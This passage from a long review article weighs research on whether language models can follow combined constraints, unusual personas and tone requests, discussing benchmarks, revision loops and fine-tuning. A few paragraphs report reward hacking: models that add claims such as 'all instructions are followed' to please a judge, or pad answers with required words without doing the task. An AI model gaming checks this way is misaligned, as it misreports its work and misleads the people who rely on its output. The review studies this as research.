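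Their evidence for the claim is thin. When they trained Llama with an adapter but without QuirkyMind's other stages, accuracy averaged 28.4%, about the same as with an untrained prompt. They didn't report this result separately for expected and unexpected views, so we can't tell whether accuracy was worse for the unexpected ones. An adapter that had learned the usual answers should have beaten the untrained prompt, which suggests that this one had learned little at all.

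The other comparison used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which most personas are lists of ordinary facts. The plain adapter was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.6% for QuirkyMind. The adapter's wording was more repetitive and its personas were slightly harder to tell from a default speaker, which gives the claim some support. But it also had the lowest score for exaggerating stereotypes, 0.725, while QuirkyMind, which is meant to avoid caricature, scored 0.862. Because most of the personas are ordinary, this test can't show what happens to unusual ones.

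*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison of prompting with ordinary adapter training. The researchers used Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, to simulate ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One version named the group in a prompt, and the other used OpinionGPT, a set of existing adapters trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

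The adapters came closer to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. Compared with the unsteered model, they also increased the variety of answers within every group, often beyond the variety among real people, while persona prompts reduced it. For political groups, both methods produced less varied answers than real people gave. So ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always make answers more uniform. But varied answers don't necessarily preserve an individual's unusual traits, since random answers are varied too.

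Williams and colleagues then tested whether the model reproduced the relationships between people's answers. If groups that care more about family also tend to respect authority more, for example, the simulated groups should too. For each pair of questions, they correlated the ten groups' average answers, first for people and then for each version of the model. They scored each version by how well its correlations correlated with the human ones. On this measure, two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 and shuffled answers scored about 0. Persona prompts scored 0.158 and the adapters 0.090. With the questions grouped into 12 broad topics, persona prompts scored 0.240 and the adapters −0.018.

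The version that matched people better question by question was slightly worse at reproducing which answers go together, and both versions did this poorly. The adapters did match the strength of the links between individual questions a little better. Each adapter was trained on only one group's posts, so nothing in the training preserved the relations between groups. A company that trained one adapter per style could have a similar problem, and checking each style's average score wouldn't reveal it.

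The study doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because each persona had one attribute and the correlations describe differences between groups, not combinations of opinions within a person. A prompt might reproduce the usual links perfectly and still fail when a user asks for an exception to them.

Training on neglected groups can also move the errors elsewhere. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, defined 63 personas by country, sex, age and education, and trained adapters on the five that a model represented worst. The training needed fewer than 1,200 pairs and, for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, reduced the mismatch with people's answers by 16.8%. All five targets improved, but afterwards the worst-represented personas were older Chinese people instead of Americans. The targets were the personas with the largest errors, which need not be the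 rarest, so this study too doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

### Adding attributes to a description

Longer descriptions are necessarily rarer. There are fewer Hispanic women over 60 with a degree than there are women, so an experiment that adds attributes changes both the number of requirements and the rarity of the combination. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this type. Five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters predicted how a person with certain characteristics would rate a text for toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness or emotion, and the predictions were compared with ratings from real people. The experiment covered every combination of the available characteristics. For toxicity there were eight characteristics, which gives 255 descriptions.

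Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that models' agreement with people generally peaked with one to three attributes. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's agreement (kappa) rose from 0.276 without a description to 0.323 when the prompt gave sexual or gender minority status and political affiliation. No model ever did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama 3.2 3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, and four of the five models did best with no description. In some cases more attributes helped, such as on emotion, where Llama did best with four or five.

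The reported peak is partly a result of plotting the best score among all combinations of each size. With eight attributes there are 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full set, so the smaller sets have many more chances to score well by luck. On toxicity, the full description did significantly worse than the best one for most models, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole peak.

Even so, the result is more about irrelevant or misleading information than about control. A person's education may be unrelated to how they rate a rude comment, but the model may still use it to predict their rating. The researchers also found that the characteristics that most influenced people's ratings weren't reliably the ones that helped a model. The manager should therefore leave out details that don't matter to the notice, but the result is no reason to drop any of the four attributes that do.

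As reported, the experiment varies only the number of attributes in the prompt. Comparing common and rare descriptions of the same length could show more about the effect of rarity.

The way a prompt conveys an attribute also affects the output. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to produce narrower and more stereotyped text. Using a name such as "Ms. Garcia" or an interview format reduced stereotyping compared with a direct label. These groups may be less common in training text, but they are also the subject of many stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't show whether rarity or existing stereotypes narrowed the answers.

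### The pull towards the usual pattern in current models

When a prompt leaves the opinion open, newer and larger models strongly exaggerate the influence of group membership. In Chen and colleagues' test, political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans had in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other larger models exaggerated this influence at least as much as Llama 3.1 8B did.

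Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on both measures, but it answered all the questions in one go with little reasoning, which may have made its answers more consistent.

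This is the best evidence that current models still favour common combinations, but it only covers what they fill in when nobody has asked for anything unusual. It shows how strong the pattern is, not how often the pattern overrides a clear request, which is $w$ in the formula above.

Bang and colleagues' method is a partial answer because it writes the exceptions into the prompt. Each persona receives a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, for many issues, a sentence stating that its views are more liberal or more conservative than those of people with similar politics. The researchers choose these details at random, without using any respondent's answers. They then adjust the personas' answers to match published totals for each party and to make each persona more consistent.

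On one survey, this brought Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues down to 1.10 times the human level, from 1.73 with an ordinary description. Some of that drop came from the adjustments. But other kinds of persona, given the same adjustments and made similarly consistent, had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 in the pattern of correlations, compared with 1.68 for the new method and 1.10 between two samples of people. Telling the model in general terms that real people often hold mixed views helped less, because it mostly made each persona's answers more random. Stating the particular exception seems to work better than asking for variety, at least on the two open models, though the gains on GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial.

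The traits that occur together in a model's output may also differ from those that occur together in people. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) used prompts to change one personality trait at a time in GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the accompanying changes in other traits with the links between traits found in people. The two sets of links correlated at about 0.4 when the prompt lowered a trait, but only between −0.11 and 0.20 when it raised one. A user therefore can't reliably predict from a combination's rarity among people whether a model will have trouble producing it, and has to test it.

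A few models refuse rare combinations outright. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes refusals to play personas that the model treated as contradictory. A user would spot a refusal but could easily miss that a notice had lost its humour.

None of these newer studies repeats Liu and colleagues' test, in which the prompt states an unusual opinion and a judge checks whether the text expresses it. They also deal with opinions and personality, where surveys show which combinations are unusual, whereas no comparable survey exists for the tone of notices about broken lifts.

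## Whether stronger models and repeated checking remove the limit

Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, so some of the failures may already be out of date. People who expect the limit on combined requests to disappear can also point to the arithmetic of joint success. If a model misses each constraint with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the failures are independent, the longest list it can complete with probability $q$ is about

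$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A model that misses 5% of constraints meets every constraint in a list of about 14 half the time. If it missed only 1%, it could handle about 69 constraints at the same success rate, roughly five times as many.

The formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays the same as the list grows, but it usually rises. If failures are independent, the share of answers with no failures is about $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of failures per answer. Claude Sonnet 5's joint success rates in Eliav's essay test then imply an average of 0.06 failures with ten rules, 0.29 with 20 and 1.43 with 40, so each doubling of the list multiplied the failures by almost five. At that rate, a model that made half as many mistakes at every length could handle a list only about a third longer with the same joint success rate. Some of the growth came from the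 limited space in a short essay, but space is limited in real requests too.

Users can also ask for more unusual constraints. A model may do well on familiar constraints because its developers trained it on them, but fail on a kind that wasn't in its training.

### Scores on unfamiliar constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called IFBench. It has 58 types of constraint that don't appear in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The researchers kept these types out of their training data and added one or two of them to each of 300 requests from real chatbot users. A program checks the answers.

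When IFBench came out in July 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. OpenAI's o3 did better than these models and the small models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained for this kind of task, the best of which reached about 54%. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. That is plausible, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the gap.

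In late November 2026, the top entry in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing company, was Grok 4.3 at medium reasoning effort, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9%. These scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2025, because the company runs only 294 of the 300 prompts, according to the website labindex.pages.dev. Still, the best models have improved a great deal in 16 months. There seem to be no published IFBench scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. If Artificial Analysis has tested any of them, they scored no higher than 82.9%, judging by its ranking.

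The rise doesn't prove that models can now follow unfamiliar constraints. IFBench's constraints have been public since its release, together with code for training on similar ones, so newer models may have been trained on them. Each prompt also has only one or two constraints, so a score of 83.3% implies that the model meets each constraint 83% to 91% of the time. Even if that rate held for longer lists, a model given ten constraints would meet all ten in only 16% to 40% of answers.

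### Whole checklists

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested longer lists of criteria that include tone and style. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a checklist of up to 20 criteria for each one. An answer passes only if a judge model, o3-mini, finds that it meets every criterion. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, with the average number of criteria in brackets.

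| Model | Single request (7.4) | Instructions from earlier in a conversation (6.1) | System prompt (9.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

The results are consistent with small gains on each criterion producing a large gain in the overall score. On single requests, GPT-5 scored nearly 15 points higher than GPT-4.1. If failures are independent, that gap corresponds to GPT-5 meeting each criterion 98.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 meeting it 95.7% of the time.

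The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so the test is harder than everyday use. The judge is a bigger concern, because its verdicts matched those of human experts with an F1 score of only 0.723, where 1 is perfect. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that an answer met, it would fail about 14% of perfect answers to single requests, which is roughly GPT-5's entire shortfall. It may also pass answers that should fail, so GPT-5's true score could be higher or lower. As models get closer to a perfect score, their results will depend more on the judge's mistakes.

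Instructions from real applications can be much harder. The best model fully met fewer than 30% of the instructions in AgentIF, according to Kutomanov. AgentIF tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better.

### Small changes to the same request

A model that scores well on one version of a request may do worse on a slightly different version. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three changed only the wording, three added a compatible requirement, which the researchers didn't score, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

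GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt 78.4% of the time, a relative fall of 18.3%. Rewording accounts for only part of the fall, since GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time. The equivalent figures were 88.7% for changed requirements and 86.5% for added ones.

The fall is also less severe than it sounds. A model that failed 4.1% of all prompts at random would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the variants are harder than the originals. It does show that one success is weak evidence about similar requests. In a smaller experiment, even loosening a word limit from 600 to 610 could turn many of Qwen3 8B's passes into failures.

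Models have improved on this measure too. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo passed all ten versions in 27.9% of groups. GPT-5 still fails on about a fifth of the groups, which is a problem for a company that sends thousands of slightly different notices.

### The generate, check and revise loop

A company can also check each draft and have the model correct it before anyone sees it:

1. The model writes a draft.
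2. A program or a judge model tests the draft against each requirement and lists the failures, for example "91 words; the limit is 79".
3. If the list is empty, the system returns the draft and stops.
4. Otherwise the model receives the request, the draft and the list of failures, usually along with earlier drafts and lists, and writes a new version.
5. The system repeats the check until a draft passes or the budget runs out.

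*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on 19 models. A program reported every violation, and the model could revise its draft up to eight times. In one task, the model had to write an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five given words or phrases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a draft had met every requirement by each stage.

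| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

For the two strongest models, the loop almost removed the limit on this task. Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain. Nine independent attempts that each succeeded 5.2% of the time would produce at least one success in only 38% of cases, and Vasileva found that repeated attempts tend to fail on the same requests. Most of the gain must have come from the feedback. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) also reports substantial gains from telling models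 which constraints their code had violated.

The strong models need few revisions in the loop. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 2.2, or just over three drafts per request, calculated from the success rates after each round. Qwen3 14B used 7.1 revisions on average and still failed more than four times in five. Each round also takes more compute than the last, because the model has to reread the earlier drafts and reports. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt takes less compute and can be tried first. In an experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, this often brought joint success back to 90% or more.

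### Why some models don't benefit

Larger models aren't always better at using feedback. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Jiang and colleagues also compared Llama with three other small models, giving both models in each pair the same first drafts. Llama did better by 42 to 77 percentage points, so its lead didn't come from better first drafts. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

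Failed runs often get stuck, and in the exact-length task 85% of them repeated an earlier draft word for word. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and reports from the conversation once a model began repeating itself. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft 42 percentage points more often at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. Allowing more revisions helped little. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

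Models that make poor use of feedback may do better if they generate several answers and a program picks one. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B, given three attempts at each prompt, outperformed Llama 3.3 70B given one. Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model in their main test. The gains from extra attempts levelled off at about 12.

Conflicting requirements can also keep a loop from finishing. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* examined DeCRIM, a 2024 method that checks and repairs each constraint separately. Fixing one of two conflicting constraints often broke the other, and the loop ran out of attempts. The paper's own method looks for conflicts before writing and adds intermediate requirements that help satisfy both constraints. It resolved up to 19.7 percentage points more conflicts and needed nearly 70% fewer turns. Vasileva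 found almost no benefit from asking models to plan, but a general request for a plan may not make a model look for conflicts. For the lift notice, a useful plan might be to keep the sentences formal and let the humour come from the lift's point of view.

### When a judge model does the checking

Jiang and colleagues' results don't extend to tone. A word counter is always right, and it shows how many words to add or cut. A judge model can flag a notice as too funny, but it may be wrong, and there is no agreed unit for how much humour to remove.

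Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested revision with a judge on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, which GPT-4.1 judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the whole checklist in 29.5% of its first answers. Its success after five turns depended on what it was told:

| Information given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Met the whole checklist after five turns |
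|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| The full checklist, but not which items had failed | 75.8% |
| The items that had failed | 94.7% |

The model could correct many of its failures but rarely found them on its own. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist, models fixed the failures they were told about but struggled with the rest. Dong and colleagues found a related weakness in two small Qwen models, whose predictions of whether they would follow a prompt were barely better than guessing.

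These gains probably overstate what the loop could do for a notice. The researchers derived many of the checklists from model answers, so naming a failed item may have given away part of the solution. The manager's criteria are already in the request, so repeating them would reveal nothing new. GPT-4.1 also reported the failures and scored the revisions, so a revision that satisfied one of its mistaken judgments would still count as a success. Running this judge cost about three cents and took about 23 seconds per problem, which is acceptable for a public notice but slow for a live chat.

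A simple calculation shows how a judge's mistakes limit the loop. Suppose that a share $s$ of drafts have the right tone, and that the judge accepts bad drafts with probability $a$ and rejects good ones with probability $b$. If every draft has the same chance of being good, the share of accepted drafts that really are good is

$$\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b)+(1-s)a}.$$

With $s = 0.3$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the judge accepts 48% of drafts. After eight revisions, more than 99% of runs will have produced an accepted notice, but only 56% of those notices will have the right tone. That is still better than the 30% without a loop. Good feedback could increase this share further by raising $s$ with each revision, but more rounds at the same $s$ would not. Cutting the judge's false acceptance rate to 5% would raise the share to 89%.

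The model may also learn to produce what the judge scores highly. When He and colleagues trained a model against a judge, it began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They stopped this by adding two criteria, one against such claims and one against answers that broke off early. A revision loop gives the model less opportunity to learn such behavior because it doesn't change the model's weights. But the model can still respond to the wording of the judge's feedback without fixing the problem.

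Even a perfect check of the constraints can reward bad writing. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studied models that were rewarded in training for passing a program's checks. Answers that went from failing the checks to passing them became worse on average, and quality fell most for constraints on words, where compliance had improved most. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure quality, so some of their successful drafts may have reached the right length with filler.

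For the lift notice, the program should count the words again after every rewrite, since a change of tone can push the text over the limit. It could also save every draft within the limit and let the manager choose the one with the right amount of humour.

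## Whether training carries over to combinations it did not include

A revision loop can only return a draft the model can write. If the model never produces a notice that is both formal and funny, the company would have to train it to do so, but it has few such notices as examples. Training could still work if the model learned formality from formal notices and humour from funny ones, and could then combine the two.

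### The held-out test

Researchers check this by leaving some combinations out of the training data. Suppose a company trains a model on notices that are formal and serious, informal and serious, or informal and funny, then asks for formal and funny ones. Each attribute has to appear somewhere in the training data, because otherwise the test would measure whether the model can produce an attribute it was never shown. If $A_{\text{seen}}$ is the accuracy on combinations in the training data and $A_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy on the others, the relative loss is

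$$G = \frac{A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{seen}}}.$$

A model may do worse on a new combination because the combination is hard to write, not because the model failed to generalise. Formal humour, for example, may be difficult even for a model trained on it. Training a second model on every combination and comparing the two on the same requests gives a cleaner test. A combination is also "new" only in the sense that this extra training left it out, since it may have appeared in the text the model first learned from.

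### Early results on small models

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, ran the test on everyday conversations. Each reply had an emotion, such as happiness, and a dialogue act, such as asking or informing. Of the 24 possible pairs, 18 appeared in training and the other six only in testing. A model with control codes, like the one Keskar and colleagues built, produced the right dialogue act in 43.15% of replies for familiar pairs and 33.50% for new ones. Its accuracy on emotion fell from 71.27% to 67.34%.

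The researchers' own method, DCG, lost only 0.11 points on acts and 0.41 on emotion. It uses one shared network to turn all the labels into artificial tokens, which the language model reads along with the conversation. It also trains the model to tell the correct labels from altered ones. For a reply $r$ to a dialogue $d$ with labels $c$, this part of the training minimises

$$-\log \frac{P(r\,|\,d,c)}{P(r\,|\,d,c) + \sum_{c'} P(r\,|\,d,c')},$$

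where each $c'$ has at least one wrong label. The loss falls when the reply becomes more likely under its true labels than under the altered ones, which discourages the model from ignoring a label. Without this term, accuracy on emotion for new pairs dropped from 70.7% to 60.4%.

However, DCG had less accuracy to lose, since it scored only about 39% on acts for familiar pairs, lower than the control-code model. On new pairs it led by 5.5 points, a real but modest advantage. The classifier's scores for acts also correlated poorly with human judgments (0.39).

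Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, had already replaced control codes with varied commands in plain English. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on commands for news stories with a given topic and length. For one topic at a time, they left the length out of every command for that topic. For example, the model might train on commands for sports stories and for short business stories, but never on a command for a short sports story. The model got both attributes right in 59.3% of the stories with held-out combinations, compared with 61.2% for a model whose training included those combinations. On Yelp reviews with a given sentiment and length, the figures were 53.7% and 54.7%.

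Each topic was held out in turn, so the comparison is close to the cleaner test and suggests that newness itself reduced performance very little. A second method, which gave the commands only to a classifier that steered the choice of each token, did far worse, with joint success falling from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews.

The small loss with plain commands is encouraging for anyone who wants to fine-tune a model on instructions. However, a story about sport can easily be long or short, whereas formality and humour may conflict. Neither study chose attributes to test such conflicts.

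### How much depends on which combinations are missing

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, compared ten methods on four sets of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, divides the combinations in three ways:

- Hold-Out leaves out one combination, and the researchers average the results over every possible choice.
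- ACD leaves out half of them, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in the training and test data differ as much as possible.
- Few-Shot trains on the smallest number of combinations that still includes every attribute.

The table gives the average accuracy per attribute, so the joint success rates would be lower. The column for familiar combinations comes from the Hold-Out test.

| Method | Familiar | New, Hold-Out | New, ACD | New, Few-Shot |
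|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Prefix (attributes trained together) | 83.8% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 57.6% |
| DCG (attributes trained together) | 79.7% | 76.7% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Control codes (attributes trained together) | 78.9% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 65.9% |
| Distribution Lens (attributes trained separately) | 84.8% | 55.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| FUDGE (classifier during writing) | 59.4% | 42.1% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
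| ChatGPT with five examples in the prompt | 56.6% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 with five examples in the prompt | 62.6% | 40.8% | 42.1% | 43.0% |

Methods that learned all the attributes together did best on new combinations, but their lead shrank as the training data covered fewer combinations. DCG lost almost nothing in the test from the paper that introduced it, but about 20 points in the harder Few-Shot test. Plain control codes lost less than DCG in the Few-Shot test, although DCG had the advantage in the earlier one.

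Distribution Lens had the highest accuracy on combinations included in training, but lost almost 30 points when a single combination was missing. It learns from text labelled for one attribute at a time, then searches for the region of its internal representation where the wanted attributes overlap. If no training text has the combination, that region may be nearly empty. This result and the mixed results that Lorandi and Belz report for adapters that set sentiment and topic together suggest that controls built separately may not work well when combined later.

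On combinations included in training, both prompted models, Llama 2 and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, scored well below the first four methods in the table. Because these models are old, the ranking is weak evidence of how well prompting works today.

Accuracy depended on which combinations were missing from training as well as how many. On one set of restaurant reviews, control codes and DCG lost almost no accuracy when the researchers left out a random half of the combinations. With the ACD choice, they lost 5.65% and 1.97% of their accuracy, respectively. When the half left out is random, the remaining half usually still contains most pairs of attributes, so a model asked for a new combination of four attributes has already been trained on most of the pairs in it.

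#### Practising on new combinations during training

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the model practise for the test. At each step it takes one batch of training texts, $B_1$, and a second batch, $B_2$, whose combinations rearrange the attributes in the first. It makes a trial update on $B_1$, measures how well the updated copy does on $B_2$, and then changes the original model to reduce both losses:

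$$L(\theta; B_1) + \lambda\, L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; B_1);\, B_2\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the trainable weights, $\alpha$ is the size of the trial update and $\lambda$ is the importance of the second batch. Training therefore favors updates that also help with combinations outside the current batch.

This method improved accuracy on new combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 3.64 points. The average gain was just under one point, which is small compared with the losses in the table. The method also can't run in the Few-Shot setting, where models need the most help, because the training data has too few combinations to rearrange.

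### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The methods so far learn from finished texts. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only requests and programs that check the answers, so a developer can create a new combination by adding constraints to a request. The version that Pyatkin and colleagues call IF-RLVR works as follows:

1. A program takes a request from a public dataset and adds up to five or six constraints, such as a length limit and a list of required words. A list of known conflicts keeps contradictory constraints apart.
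2. The model in training writes 16 answers.
3. Small programs check every constraint in every answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the constraints that the answer meets.
4. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares the answers with each other and makes the better ones more likely.

If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual form of GRPO gives the answer an advantage of

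$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a notice has three checkable constraints and four drafts meet three, two, two and one of them. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first draft more likely and the last one less likely. Drafts get partial credit, so the model can improve before it meets all three constraints.

Developers still use this approach. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, has a stage with 14,000 requests that each contain two to six checkable constraints. The reward was still rising when that stage ended.

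#### New kinds of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, then tested them on IFBench, which contains none of those types. The table shows how this training affected an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's scores, including on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to rate general answers.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval, familiar types | IFBench, new types | AlpacaEval 2 |
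|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with a reward for answer quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

A gain of 19 points on new types is good evidence that the model learned more than a fixed set of tricks. Any combination that includes a new type is also new, so this test is in one way harder than holding out pairs of familiar attributes. But a program can check these constraints, and skills such as counting and copying probably transfer between them more easily than control of formality transfers to funny text.

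Training with up to five or six constraints per request led to better results on IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval's requests have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. These tests don't show whether training with few constraints per request helps with requests that have more.

Transfer was also incomplete within a single type. In one experiment, a model was trained on one range of length limits, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range, while a model trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as that model or better. For the lift notice, the company should therefore train on many word limits, both below and above 80.

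Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation, using the same requests and the same starting model. GRPO led by ten points on IFEval, the familiar benchmark, but by only 1.3 on IFBench.

#### The cost to the rest of the answer

Training with a reward that checks only the constraints can make responses worse overall, as the fall on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3 shows. In one example, the prompt contained a maths problem, a minimum length and a list of words to include, and the trained model repeated the words in bold type without attempting the problem. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by only one to two points.

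As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model, which scores how good an answer is overall. If $V$ is the reward for constraints and $S$ the quality score, the final reward for an answer that earns some credit is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } S \le 7. \end{cases}$$

Adding a reward for answer quality restored most of the lost quality. But the resulting model lost about three quarters of the gain on new constraint types, which Pyatkin and colleagues understate when they describe the model as slightly worse at following instructions. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the quality reward may not have caused the whole loss. Still, quoting the gain from one version with the answer quality of the other would describe a model that neither run produced.

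### Rewards for tone and style

A program can't judge whether an answer is funny, so *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a judge model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. An answer scores 1 if it meets all the program-checked constraints and 0 otherwise. It gets a second score in the same way for the judged constraints, and the reward is the average of the two. The training set has about 22,000 requests, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

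The experiments started from a version of Tülu 3 from before its preference training and varied the checker. CFBench covers a wider range of constraints than IFEval.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge model for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Programs and judge model | 84.5 | 72.0 |

When only programs checked its outputs during training, the model improved on IFEval but got worse on CFBench. Training only on word limits and required phrases could therefore make a model worse at handling other requirements. Using both kinds of check worked best. The trained model also improved on most IFEval constraint types that were missing from its training data. It improved on system prompts and longer conversations too, although it had trained only on single requests.

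The model did not lose general quality either. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but it started so low that it had little room to fall. Pyatkin and colleagues started with a model already trained on preferences, so the two results don't show that a judge prevents the loss of quality.

The weak point is the judge, QwQ-32B, which identified the better of two answers only 48.1% of the time when they differed on a style or content constraint. Ties may explain part of this, since a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can pass or fail both answers. Even so, its verdicts are a rough guide for teaching a model the difference between mildly funny and very funny.

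### Training on more than ten constraints

In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 examples with much longer lists of constraints, many with more than ten. They extracted properties from existing answers, such as a paragraph count or a polite tone. Language models then added these properties to the request and produced new answers, and a vote among models picked the best one. The researchers fine-tuned on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with the share of constraints met as the reward.

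The table gives results for the hardest of four levels. Each figure is the percentage of answers that met every constraint of that kind.

| Model | All judged constraints | All program-checked constraints | Every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 40.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on RECAST | 54.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
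| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |

Fine-tuning clearly improved results on judged constraints, which include tone and style, but the joint success rate stayed very low. The gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain. The joint rate rose from 4.5% to 7.0%, which would be five more successful answers if each level had 200 requests, as the half-point steps in the scores suggest. At the level below, Qwen's joint rate fell from 6.5% to 4.5% after reinforcement learning.

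The paper's headline figure for this model is an "average satisfaction rate" of 32.33%, which averages all three kinds of score over the four levels. The judged constraints raise that average. The average joint success rate is about 10%, compared with 8% for Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version. Training on long lists helped, but it didn't make a small model reliable at following them.

### When none of the answers succeeds

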